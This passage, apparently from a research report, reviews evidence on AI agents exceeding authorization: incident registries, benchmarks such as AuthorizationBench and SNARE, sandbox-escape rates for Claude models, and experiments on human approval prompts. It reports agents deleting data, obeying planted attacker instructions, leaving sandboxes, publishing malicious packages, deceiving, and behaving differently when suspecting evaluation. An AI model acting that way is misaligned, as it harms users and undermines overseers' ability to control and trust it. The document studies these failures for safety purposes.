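### Crash rates compared with human drivers

These failures are not typical of driverless cars. In a February 2026 letter, Waymo reported that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. KQED reports that the company's figure for San Francisco is 88%.

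Waymo calculated these figures itself, and comparisons with human drivers are reliable only if they cover similar roads and count crashes the same way. But even if the true human rate were only half of Waymo's estimate, Waymo's cars would still have had 80% fewer serious crashes.

The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles, or roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would on average have only one or two fatal crashes over the distance in Waymo's comparison, too few to show a reliable difference.

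Crash rates also leave out most of the harm from the power cut. A car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything still adds crash-free miles to the record. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found disruptions to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. There is no comparable count for human drivers, so it is unclear whether Waymo's cars cause such problems more or less often.

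An average over ordinary days is also a poor guide to an earthquake, when many cars could stop at once and block evacuation routes. San Francisco's agencies argue that this risk grows with the size of the fleet, and they want companies to test their emergency plans with the city. These tests would be useful even if driverless cars are much safer on a normal day.

Regulators can restrict Waymo's cars in one setting without rejecting their overall safety record. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, calling the situation an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order followed the cars' encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

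## What collections of incidents can and cannot show

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because it knows how many miles its cars have driven. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for software agents, such as how many commands they run or how many their users refuse. Researchers have instead collected reports of failures. Three collections from 2026 are good evidence of how agents fail, but they can't show how often agents fail or whether human approval prevents harm.

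### Where the records come from

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record must include a word-for-word quotation from a source they could retrieve. The quotation establishes that someone made the claim, but not that the claim is correct.

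The registry separates realized harm, which a real party suffered, from a demonstration that harm was possible. The Replit deletion counts as realized harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. That counts as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

The 290 file reports from Zhong and colleagues are narrower in subject. The team confirmed harm in 158, while another 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage. The team excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled the first 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

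*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure. The incidents come from two public databases that rely mainly on the press, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. The paper's definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. In one incident, an Alexa speaker played loud music at 2 a.m. in an empty apartment until the police unplugged it.

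| Collection | Records | Main sources | Records without confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | 17 kinds, from security advisories to court records | 303 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 290 | Issues that users filed on GitHub | 132 |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 | Press reports, through two databases | Left out if the agent caused no failure or harm |

Adding the three totals would count some events more than once, such as the Replit deletion, which is in both the registry and the taxonomy. None of the collections is complete. Wang and colleagues checked 280 random records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in their collection, which suggests that they missed about 230. The 23 fitted the existing categories, so the missed records affect the counts more than the list of failure types.

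Collections also repeat the mistakes of their sources. Wang and colleagues describe Summer Yue's emails as "irreversibly deleted", which her quoted posts do not establish. They also write that Amazon's Kiro bypassed a two-person sign-off, which does not fit Amazon's account of a misconfigured role. Two members of the team coded a fifth of the incidents independently and agreed closely, but this shows that they classified the press reports consistently, not that the reports were accurate.

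### What went wrong in the file reports

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in the model, the harness and the user's review of the agent's actions. A report can have several causes, so the counts for the causes add up to more than the 290 reports.

| Source of the problem | Reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | It took a wrong action (130), failed to follow an instruction (56) or obeyed an attacker's hidden instructions (21) |
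| Harness | 218 | Its safeguards failed (147), or its fixed rules were too loose or too strict for the task (130) |
| User review | 105 | The user had approved actions in advance (80), or the prompt did not show what the action would do (31) |

The most common wrong action was pursuing the wrong goal, such as deleting files the user had asked the agent to archive. In 50 reports the agent understood the task but did more than the user had asked, and in 27 it misused a tool.

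The agent ignored an instruction in 38 reports, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its prompt during compaction. A better model might follow more of the instructions it receives, but it can't follow one that the harness has removed. The split is probably rough because a user sees the same behavior either way. Yue's case is uncertain for this reason.

The harness has the highest count, but that doesn't make it the main cause. When a model issues a bad command and a filter lets it through, the report can count against both. After almost any accident, an investigator can also name a safeguard that would have stopped it. The authors also had a reason to look closely at harnesses, because they built YoloFS, the file system that takes over part of the harness's protection.

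Reporting habits probably also distort the damage figures. A user who restores a file in a minute has little reason to write about it, so the share of permanent losses among all accidents is probably below the 40% in these reports. An agent that notices its mistake and repairs it at once may never appear in a report, so the 68% share of agents that carried on regardless is probably too high.

Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this is known, later in 10%, and never in 8%. People can't report harm they haven't noticed, and the cases in the last group came from security researchers and typically involved silent leaks of passwords or keys. Harm could therefore go unnoticed in much more than 8% of incidents.

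The 105 reports involving user review are the most relevant to human authorization. In 80 of them, the user had turned off the approval step and let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, so at least six reports had both problems. The study has no category for a user who read a clear prompt and made the wrong decision, so it can't show how often that happens. The 105 reports may also include weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone.

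### Approval and harm in the registry

Kumar and colleagues give harm figures by level of autonomy for 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Realized harm appears in 8% of the records for approval-gated systems, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. They warn against treating the nearly sevenfold difference between the first and last figures as a strong argument for approval gates, and their breakdown shows why.

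| How the event became public | Approval-gated: records with harm | Fully autonomous: records with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse in real use | 1 of 1 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 1 of 1 | 13 of 16 |
| Vulnerability disclosure | 0 of 13 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

The first two rows are field events, which happened while people were using the systems. In a vulnerability disclosure, someone reports a flaw in a product, usually so that the vendor can fix it before an attacker finds it, so these reports rarely involve harm. Research demonstrations rarely do either.

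Only two of the 25 approval-gated records are field events, compared with 33 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. The approval-gated group's harm rate is low mainly because almost all of its records are disclosures or demonstrations. Both of its field events caused harm. If field events made up the same share of this group as of the fully autonomous group, and all of them caused harm, its harm rate would be 56%, slightly higher than the fully autonomous group's 54%.

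Kumar and colleagues make a similar adjustment using the whole registry, giving every level of autonomy the same mix of field events, disclosures and demonstrations. The harm rates then become 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated systems, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. Harm no longer rises steeply with autonomy, but the figure for approval-gated systems is based on just three field events, so it can't show that approval is useless.

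The adjustment could also hide a real benefit. When a person refuses a dangerous command, there is usually no accident to report, so a gate that works reduces the number of field events without necessarily changing the share of remaining events that cause harm. We would expect two field events in 25 records if approval worked very well, but also if few people used agents with approval switched on, or if researchers were especially keen to test products that advertise it. The registry cannot distinguish between these explanations.

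The labels are also a problem because Kumar and colleagues code the autonomy an agent exercised during the event, regardless of what the product offers. If a user turns off approval prompts and the agent then deletes a folder, the incident goes in a more autonomous group. The approval-gated group therefore leaves out one of the most common ways approval fails. The registry's highest autonomy level is also narrow. It excludes Replit's agent, which counts as semi-autonomous because it was working on a task from its user, even though no human made a decision between that task and the deletion.

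Wang and colleagues use only two levels of autonomy, which are no better for judging approval because an agent counts as highly autonomous even if the user approved its plan before it started. Of the 60 incidents in which nobody had time to intervene, 54 involved high autonomy. That is plausible, but it follows partly from the definitions, since a highly autonomous agent is one that acts while the user is not involved. All 12 kinds of failure appeared at both levels, so keeping the user involved at every step does not rule any of them out.

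### The missing denominator

A count of published incidents depends on three things:

published incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that become public

The number of recorded incidents can rise because agents perform more tasks, because each task becomes riskier, or because people report more of the incidents that occur. If the number of tasks doubles and nothing else changes, the number of incidents doubles too, although each task is as safe as before. To estimate the risk per task, researchers need to know how many tasks agents performed and estimate how much harm goes unreported.

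In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimate that chatbot conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to about 33%. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. But a count of bad responses alone would have suggested that chatbots were getting worse when each conversation was probably becoming safer.

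The same problem affects the 80 file reports in which the user had approved actions in advance. Without the number of tasks done with and without prompts, these reports cannot show how much riskier it is to switch the prompts off. They make up 28% of the collection, close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that were starting in bypass mode, which switches them off, in mid-2026. This similarity does not establish that bypass mode adds almost no risk, because the reports cover 13 products and two years, and some users may not have mentioned their settings. People may also choose bypass mode for different kinds of work.

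Incidents are also publicized unevenly. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns on its website that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked". Of the 336 registry records used for the autonomy figures, 75 come from *Embrace the Red*, an independent security research site, and none of these involved realized harm. Leaving them out raises the overall share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31%.

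Databases built from news have a different bias. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the press favours surprising or controversial events, and that the number of articles attached to an incident can depend on how much time one volunteer has. A contributor to the AI Incident Database described searching until further articles added nothing new or time ran out.

### Approvals that worked

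Suppose agents at one company propose 20 destructive commands in a year, and reviewers refuse 18 and mistakenly approve two. At a second company, agents propose only two such commands, and reviewers approve both. If both companies publish their accidents, their records will look the same, even though reviewers at the first company stopped 90% of the destructive commands and reviewers at the second stopped none.

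The 18 refusals are unlikely to become public. A user who refuses a deletion still has the files, and a company gains little by announcing that its agent nearly deleted a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe the steps an event must pass to enter an incident database. The first is a harm that someone can detect, and a successful refusal usually leaves none. Outsiders do know that a person stopped a vending agent from reselling MacBooks for $5 each, because the agent's operators were writing up an experiment.

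Companies could fill much of this gap by logging near misses, or failures someone catches before the action runs. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working with the organizations that hold such records, and cites aviation as a field with a mature confidential reporting system. But voluntary reports would not be enough. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA says the aviation reports it collects cannot be used to estimate how often events happen.

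A harness could log each request for approval and the user's answer automatically, because every request already passes through it, whereas a pilot has to fill in a form. Someone would still have to judge which refusals prevented damage, since users also refuse harmless commands.

### What users report and what they experience

Public complaints may not show which failures are most common. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to find 6,623 descriptions of failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, and sorted the descriptions into 23 categories. They then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios and asked whether the same thing had happened to them.

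How often people complained about a category of failure on Reddit had almost no relation to how many users had experienced it (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.03). Excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3% of the Reddit descriptions, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. None of the 73 participants had mentioned it when first asked to recall a failure.

Agents that took a consequential step without asking account for 4.2% of the descriptions, and agents that asked unnecessarily account for 1.2%. This difference does not show that the first failure is more common. Users rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, and few people post about minor annoyances.

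The survey does not supply the missing rates, because participants said whether they had ever experienced each failure, not how many times. Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, so the survey could have missed a relationship between complaints and experience. Participants also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. If they are right, both the posts and the survey will miss some of the most serious failures.

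### The authors' commercial interest

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer, the software company Anaconda, sells security products for agents. In August 2026, Anaconda (2026) announced that it had bought Enkrypt AI, whose products check agents for weaknesses and add safeguards. Enkrypt AI's chief executive, Sahil Agarwal, is one of the registry's authors.

A company that sells safeguards benefits if agents look dangerous without them, and the 54% figure would make an effective advertisement. To its credit, the paper explains why nobody should use it as one. Readers can check individual records because each links to its source, but the choice of events and labels is harder to check. One curator made or settled the original labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so the paper has no measure of whether two people working independently would have chosen the same labels. A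 planned correction process, independent of the employer, was not running when the data were frozen.

The registry's website describes the data less carefully than the paper does. It says the data could turn a claim such as "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents" into "a query, not an opinion". Such a query would cover only the incidents in the registry, which may differ greatly from agent incidents overall.

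### What fuller reports could add

Even when a loss is well documented, the facts needed to judge the human role in it are often missing. Wang and colleagues note that neither of their source databases records whether a checkpoint existed, how many actions the agent took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. In the registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records do not show how any safeguard performed.

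Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal to standardize reporting from a coalition of more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia and Cisco. Participants would have to disclose certain mishaps involving agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. Such records could settle disputes like the one over whether Kiro asked for approval. Readers could not calculate a failure rate from the disclosures unless companies also reported how much their agents do and how often people stop them.

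Legal duties to report incidents are limited. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU requires reports of serious incidents for some AI systems but does not require authorities to publish those reports, and California's law covers only a few developers.

### Failures that tests leave out

Test designers can use the collections without a denominator, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. They can then check whether their tests would catch it. Kumar and colleagues did this with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases. In every one, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, but 92 of the registry's records describe failures with no attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm.

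An agent could therefore pass all 1,054 cases and still delete a live database during a code freeze, as Replit's agent did. To test for that kind of failure, designers would have to vary the agent's workload, its permissions and the state of the system it works on, without adding hostile text.

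## How often agents exceed their authorization in controlled tests

Researchers can calculate a failure rate from a controlled test, but not from a collection of incidents, because in a test they know how many tasks they gave the agent. AuthorizationBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, contains 286 tasks. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The researchers modelled the tasks on known failures, so this rate does not apply directly to everyday work.

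### How AuthorizationBench works

Every task has an authorization contract, which lists the actions that fall outside the user's instruction. An agent can take one of these actions and still complete the task, as the forum reply example showed.

Zhang and colleagues turned each of 44 documented cases into a task on simulated services, then made 242 more tasks by changing the setting, the harm the excluded action would do, or the pressure on the agent to take it. Their opening example, in which an agent deletes email when asked only for suggestions, closely resembles what happened to Summer Yue's inbox.

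Most of these pressures are ordinary. An instruction may be vague or outdated, or the permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. A colleague with no authority may say an extra step is sensible. In 118 of the tasks, the pressure comes from an attacker who plants a command or forges an approval.

The test system does not block the excluded actions, but every task can be finished without them. An AI judge compared each run with the contract, and a human reviewer agreed with its verdict on authorization in 97 of 100 sampled runs. The team tested four models in three harnesses, each at low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 24 configurations.

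### Completion and reasoning effort

The lowest rate was 10.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both models ran at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

Agents that were better at finishing tasks were no better at staying within their authorization. Across all agents, oversteps occurred in 19.1% of completed runs and 19.7% of uncompleted runs. GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed about 95% of their tasks, but GLM overstepped far more often. In one failed run, the user asked an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash for a quarterly target that was in the agent's workspace. The agent searched elsewhere, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

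The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). But with more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. This may be because more reasoning can help a model recognize a limit but can also lead it to justify ignoring that limit, as Mythos 5 did before it uploaded its package to PyPI.

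Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the combinations of agent and task. If each run had carried an independent 19.2% risk of overstepping, that share would have been about 47%, so agents tend to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. A user who has seen an agent do one job properly has some reason to trust it with that job again, but much less reason to trust it with a different one.

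### Ordinary pressure and malicious instructions

In 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the source of the pressure, agents exceeded their authorization in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under attack. All four models did so more often under ordinary pressure, although for GLM 5.3 the difference could be due to chance.

Developers have worked hard to teach models to ignore planted instructions, which may be why the attacks did worse. A vague request from the real user gives a model less reason to be suspicious. The result does not mean that attackers are the smaller danger, because these tasks used fixed attack texts, and a real attacker can keep rewriting a message until it works.

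Another 91 pairs compared excluded actions that would cause direct harm, such as leaking private data, with ones that would not. Agents overstepped at a rate of 17.9% when the action would cause harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference small enough to be chance. Since agents were not clearly more careful when more was at stake, a developer designing approval gates cannot assume that an agent will overstep only when the action is harmless.

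### Agents that asked the user

The agents could send the user a question at any time, and in 31.8% of runs they did so before finishing. They overstepped in 14.0% of these runs (306 of 2,182), compared with 21.6% of the rest (1,009 of 4,682). Oversteps were less common in runs with a question for every model, at both effort levels and in all three harnesses. After adjustment for model, harness, effort and type of work, the odds of an overstep were 40% lower when the agent had asked.

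This association could arise even if asking had no effect. The agents decided when to ask, and the limit is easier to notice in some tasks than in others. When the limit is easy to notice, an agent may be more likely both to ask and to stay within it. The adjustment accounts for broad types of work, such as finance or travel, but not for differences between individual tasks.

Here is an invented example in which asking does nothing at all:

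| Kind of task | Runs | Runs in which the agent asks | Overstep rate, whether or not it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is easy to notice | 100 | 60 | 10% |
| The limit is hard to notice | 100 | 20 | 25% |

The agents that ask overstep in 11 of 80 runs (about 14%), compared with 24 of 120 (20%) for those that do not ask. This gap is nearly as large as the real one, but it comes entirely from the mix of tasks. An experiment could remove this problem by requiring agents to ask in a random half of the runs.

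In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked a question and overstepped, the first question came after the first overstep and so could not have prevented it. The headline comparison still counts nearly all of these runs against the agents that asked, so it may understate how much an early question helps. Leaving out the late questions would also be unfair, because an agent that oversteps immediately never has a chance to ask first.

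These tests also make asking the user look more effective than it would be in practice, because another AI model played the user. It always replied, it had a list of the excluded actions, and it had to refuse any of them that the agent proposed, whatever reason the agent gave. The result therefore shows, at best, the value of asking someone who is always available and already knows the right answer. In real use, Baude was at lunch when his agent deleted his lecture notes, and Claude Code's users approved nearly all of their permission prompts.

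Real users may also approve requests without reading them. If Emily, the user in the inbox example, approved a request to delete some threads this way, the deletion would arguably be authorized and not count as an overstep, but she would still lose the threads. Asking careless users frequent questions could therefore lower the measured rate of oversteps without protecting anyone. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real users are needed before anyone can claim that asking causes the lower rate.

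### Stating the limit in the prompt

A user can also try to prevent an overstep by stating the limit at the start. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps. Its May 2026 test, OverEager-Gen, has 500 scenarios in which a coding agent gets a harmless request.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. In the team's illustration, three of the four coding products deleted `.env.old`.

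The team wrote fixed rules for detecting oversteps and checked every scenario with three scripted agents, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. They kept a scenario only if the cautious script broke fewer rules than the overeager one. In a sample of 50 runs, human reviewers agreed with 19 of the 25 oversteps the rules had flagged and found none the rules had missed, so the published rates are probably somewhat high.

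For the experiment on stated limits, the team used a separate set of 76 scenarios. Each came in two versions, identical except that one included a passage setting out what the user had authorized. These are the results for Claude Code with three different models:

| Model in Claude Code | Overstep rate with the passage | Overstep rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
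| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The result in the team's summary, the rise from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of the 76 scenarios), comes from Claude Code running another company's model. With Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6, the passage helped a little less and did not prevent every overstep.

The effect was much smaller in the 500 main scenarios, where the team also varied the wording, the files and other features. With GLM-4.6, agents overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that did not mention the limit, 2.6 percentage points more than in those that stated it explicitly. That gap could be chance. Qu and colleagues say the other changes diluted the effect, but varying other features evenly does not by itself shrink an average effect. More likely, the 76 scenarios were unusually sensitive to a stated limit. The team says it selected them by hand and calls their result an upper bound.

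Stating the limit is still worthwhile, because it takes one sentence and may help a lot in some situations. Researchers should also test agents on limits that aren't stated, because an agent that stays within limits it has just read may still be poor at working them out, and users seldom write them all down.

### Harnesses that ask and harnesses that do not

OverEager-Gen also appears to offer strong evidence for harnesses that ask before continuing. The paper describes OpenHands, an open-source harness, as one of these, and agents running in it overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of scenarios, depending on the model. The rates were 5.4% to 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which the paper calls permissive. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of scenarios in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. Agents in OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than those in the other harnesses,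 so their lower rates did not come from leaving work undone.

A second test by the same team, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also from May, gave the opposite ranking. The team deliberately searched for tasks on which each agent would overstep. They started with 1,000 scenarios and ran them in batches of ten. After each batch, software estimated which kinds of scenario were causing the most oversteps and chose more of those, keeping the number of each kind between a minimum and a maximum. The software also added pressure, for example by telling the agent that a demonstration was five minutes away.

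Across 10,000 runs with four harnesses and five models, agents exceeded their authorization in 19.5% of runs. The rate ranged from 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands.

AuthorizationBench also included OpenHands, so there are three results to compare. The figures below are averages across models, and those for OverEager-Gen cover the three models that the team ran in all four harnesses.

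| Test | OpenHands | Other harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| OverEager-Gen | 1.9% | 8.5% to 17.4% |
| SNARE | 36.2% | 11.2% to 16.1% |
| AuthorizationBench | 18.1% | 19.6% and 19.7% |

The tests used different versions of the software and mostly different models, but the scoring probably explains much of the difference. SNARE also flags any run in which the agent adds or deletes a file without being asked. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this includes changes the user would have accepted. A harness that leaves a log or working notes in the folder would score badly under this rule, even if it handled the user's own files carefully.

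SNARE may have counted some authorized actions as oversteps. Two scenarios explicitly allowed the action, but it was still flagged in all 19 combinations of harness and model that ran them. The sentences that the software could add to a prompt also included "Feel free to clean up anything else", which many people would read as giving them wider authority.

The low rate for OpenHands in OverEager-Gen is weak evidence that asking prevents oversteps, because harnesses also differ in their built-in instructions, their tools and how they manage the prompt. A better test, which none of the three studies ran, would keep the harness and model the same and switch only the asking on and off.

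The harness clearly has some effect on how often agents exceed their authorization. In AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. Qu and colleagues attribute 56% of the variation in SNARE to the harness, 21% to the model, and the rest to particular combinations of the two. The rule about files may inflate the harness's share, but a developer can evidently change an agent's conduct by changing only the harness.

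### Newer models and the sandbox test

There is also evidence that models themselves can improve quickly. Anthropic put several in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covers the results:

| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
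|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, left the sandbox about one-twelfth as often as its predecessor, Mythos 5, which had published malicious software on PyPI during a security test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse. The improvement should therefore reach ordinary users as well as the organizations with access to Mythos.

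Training is the most likely reason for such a large fall, but Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. It voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an early version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole fall, since Opus 5.5 voiced it less often and had almost the same rate.

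An agent can also exceed a user's request without leaving its sandbox. Emily's agent had legitimate access to her mailbox and never left it, so a test for sandbox escapes would not have detected a problem.

In September, the *System Card* (2026) for the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior "low", up from the company's earlier estimate of "very low", citing uncertainty after the intrusions during security tests. Anthropic's November assessment of Mythos 5.2 also rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low.

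New models are not always an improvement. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

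Shelving a model is also a human decision, but people make it before any user has given the model a task. The people deciding on GPT-6.1 Astra could look at its conduct across many tests, whereas someone answering an approval prompt sees one command and has to judge it immediately.

### What a rate of one in five means in use

Each task in AuthorizationBench contains a situation chosen because it might lead an agent to exceed its authorization. Most everyday requests probably contain no such situation. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them, but that would be true only if the user's tasks were like those in the benchmark.

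Suppose an agent does 5,000 tasks a year for a company. It oversteps in 19.2% of the tasks that resemble the benchmark and never in the others. The number of oversteps then depends on how common the risky tasks are:

| Share of tasks that resemble the benchmark | Risky tasks a year | Oversteps a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 19 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 192 |

Nobody has measured how often agents exceed their authorization in ordinary use. AuthorizationBench and SNARE had similar overall rates, 19.2% and 19.5%, but the match does not make one in five a more reliable estimate for ordinary use, because SNARE's software selected tasks that produced oversteps. SNARE and the earlier OverEager-Gen share 12 combinations of harness and model, though a few of the model versions differed. On those combinations, the average rate was 22.1% in SNARE and 9.8% in OverEager-Gen.

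The benchmark rates could also be too low for some kinds of work. The judge in AuthorizationBench does not count unauthorized actions that are missing from the agent's contract. Each run is limited to five minutes and 35 turns, which leaves little time for an early instruction to drop out of the prompt. By contrast, Anthropic's agents had been working for hours when they entered other companies' systems.

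The team also decided which tasks would involve direct harm, and 185 of the 286 do. The results therefore cannot show what share of real oversteps would harm a user.

Comparisons between models on the same test are more reliable if the test counts the right actions, but they go out of date quickly. AuthorizationBench appeared in October 2026 but did not include Mythos 5.2 or any GPT-6 model, and the tests from May used even older models.

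A company that wants to know how often its own agents exceed their authorization could write contracts for a random sample of the tasks it delegates. If its agents answer customer complaints, the excluded actions might include issuing a refund or closing an account without approval. The company could run the agents on copies of those tasks and count how often they took an excluded action. It would need a large sample, because most runs would probably include no overstep. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a test of 300 tasks would find no oversteps about three times out of four.

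## Whether people who are asked to approve catch the error

Unlike the simulated user in AuthorizationBench, real approvers have no list of the actions they should refuse. In three experiments from 2026, the share of bad actions that people stopped ranged from about one in seven to three in four, depending mainly on how often bad requests appeared and what the approvers could see.

### Three experiments

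Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have been less careful than real users, but they also knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic does not say how it chose when the dangerous command would appear. If it appeared after a set time, testers who click through prompts quickly would have answered more of them by then, and some of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts with its own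 classifier.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a limit the user had set. Each volunteer used one of four displays. In one scenario, the user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

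| What the approver saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

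Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from reorganizing the information could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the bad requests, and they took twice as long as those who saw only a short description.

In the third experiment of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a scripted day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading recent bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

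Not all of the participants' approvals were mistakes. Thirty of 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. A user who knowingly agrees to an extra step has authorized it. Yan's figure therefore includes extra steps that participants accepted as well as errors that they missed.

Half of the requests in Hossain's experiment were bad, as were more than a third in Yan's, but Anthropic's testers saw only one bad request in a whole session. Someone who has just refused a bad request has reason to look for another. Because errors are rare in ordinary use, Anthropic's low figure may be closer to what happens in practice, although the three experiments also differed in their tasks and participants.

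### Fatigue, bias and lack of practice

Approval fatigue develops because "yes" is nearly always the right answer. A person who has approved a hundred harmless commands learns that reading them is a waste of time, and approves the next one without reading it. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is consistent with this but does not prove it, because a careful reader would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine. The fall from 17% to 5% in the experiment is better evidence.

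Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. They may be objecting to an approach they dislike rather than to a danger, but they are evidently reading the plans. Most users have a view on whether a plan fits what they want, but many have none on whether a particular shell command is safe.

Tired users also switch the prompts off, as they had in 80 of the 290 file reports. According to Anthropic, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can do nearly anything the user can. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A "don't ask again" button does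 treat it that way, so a user who clicks it out of impatience can grant a lasting permission.

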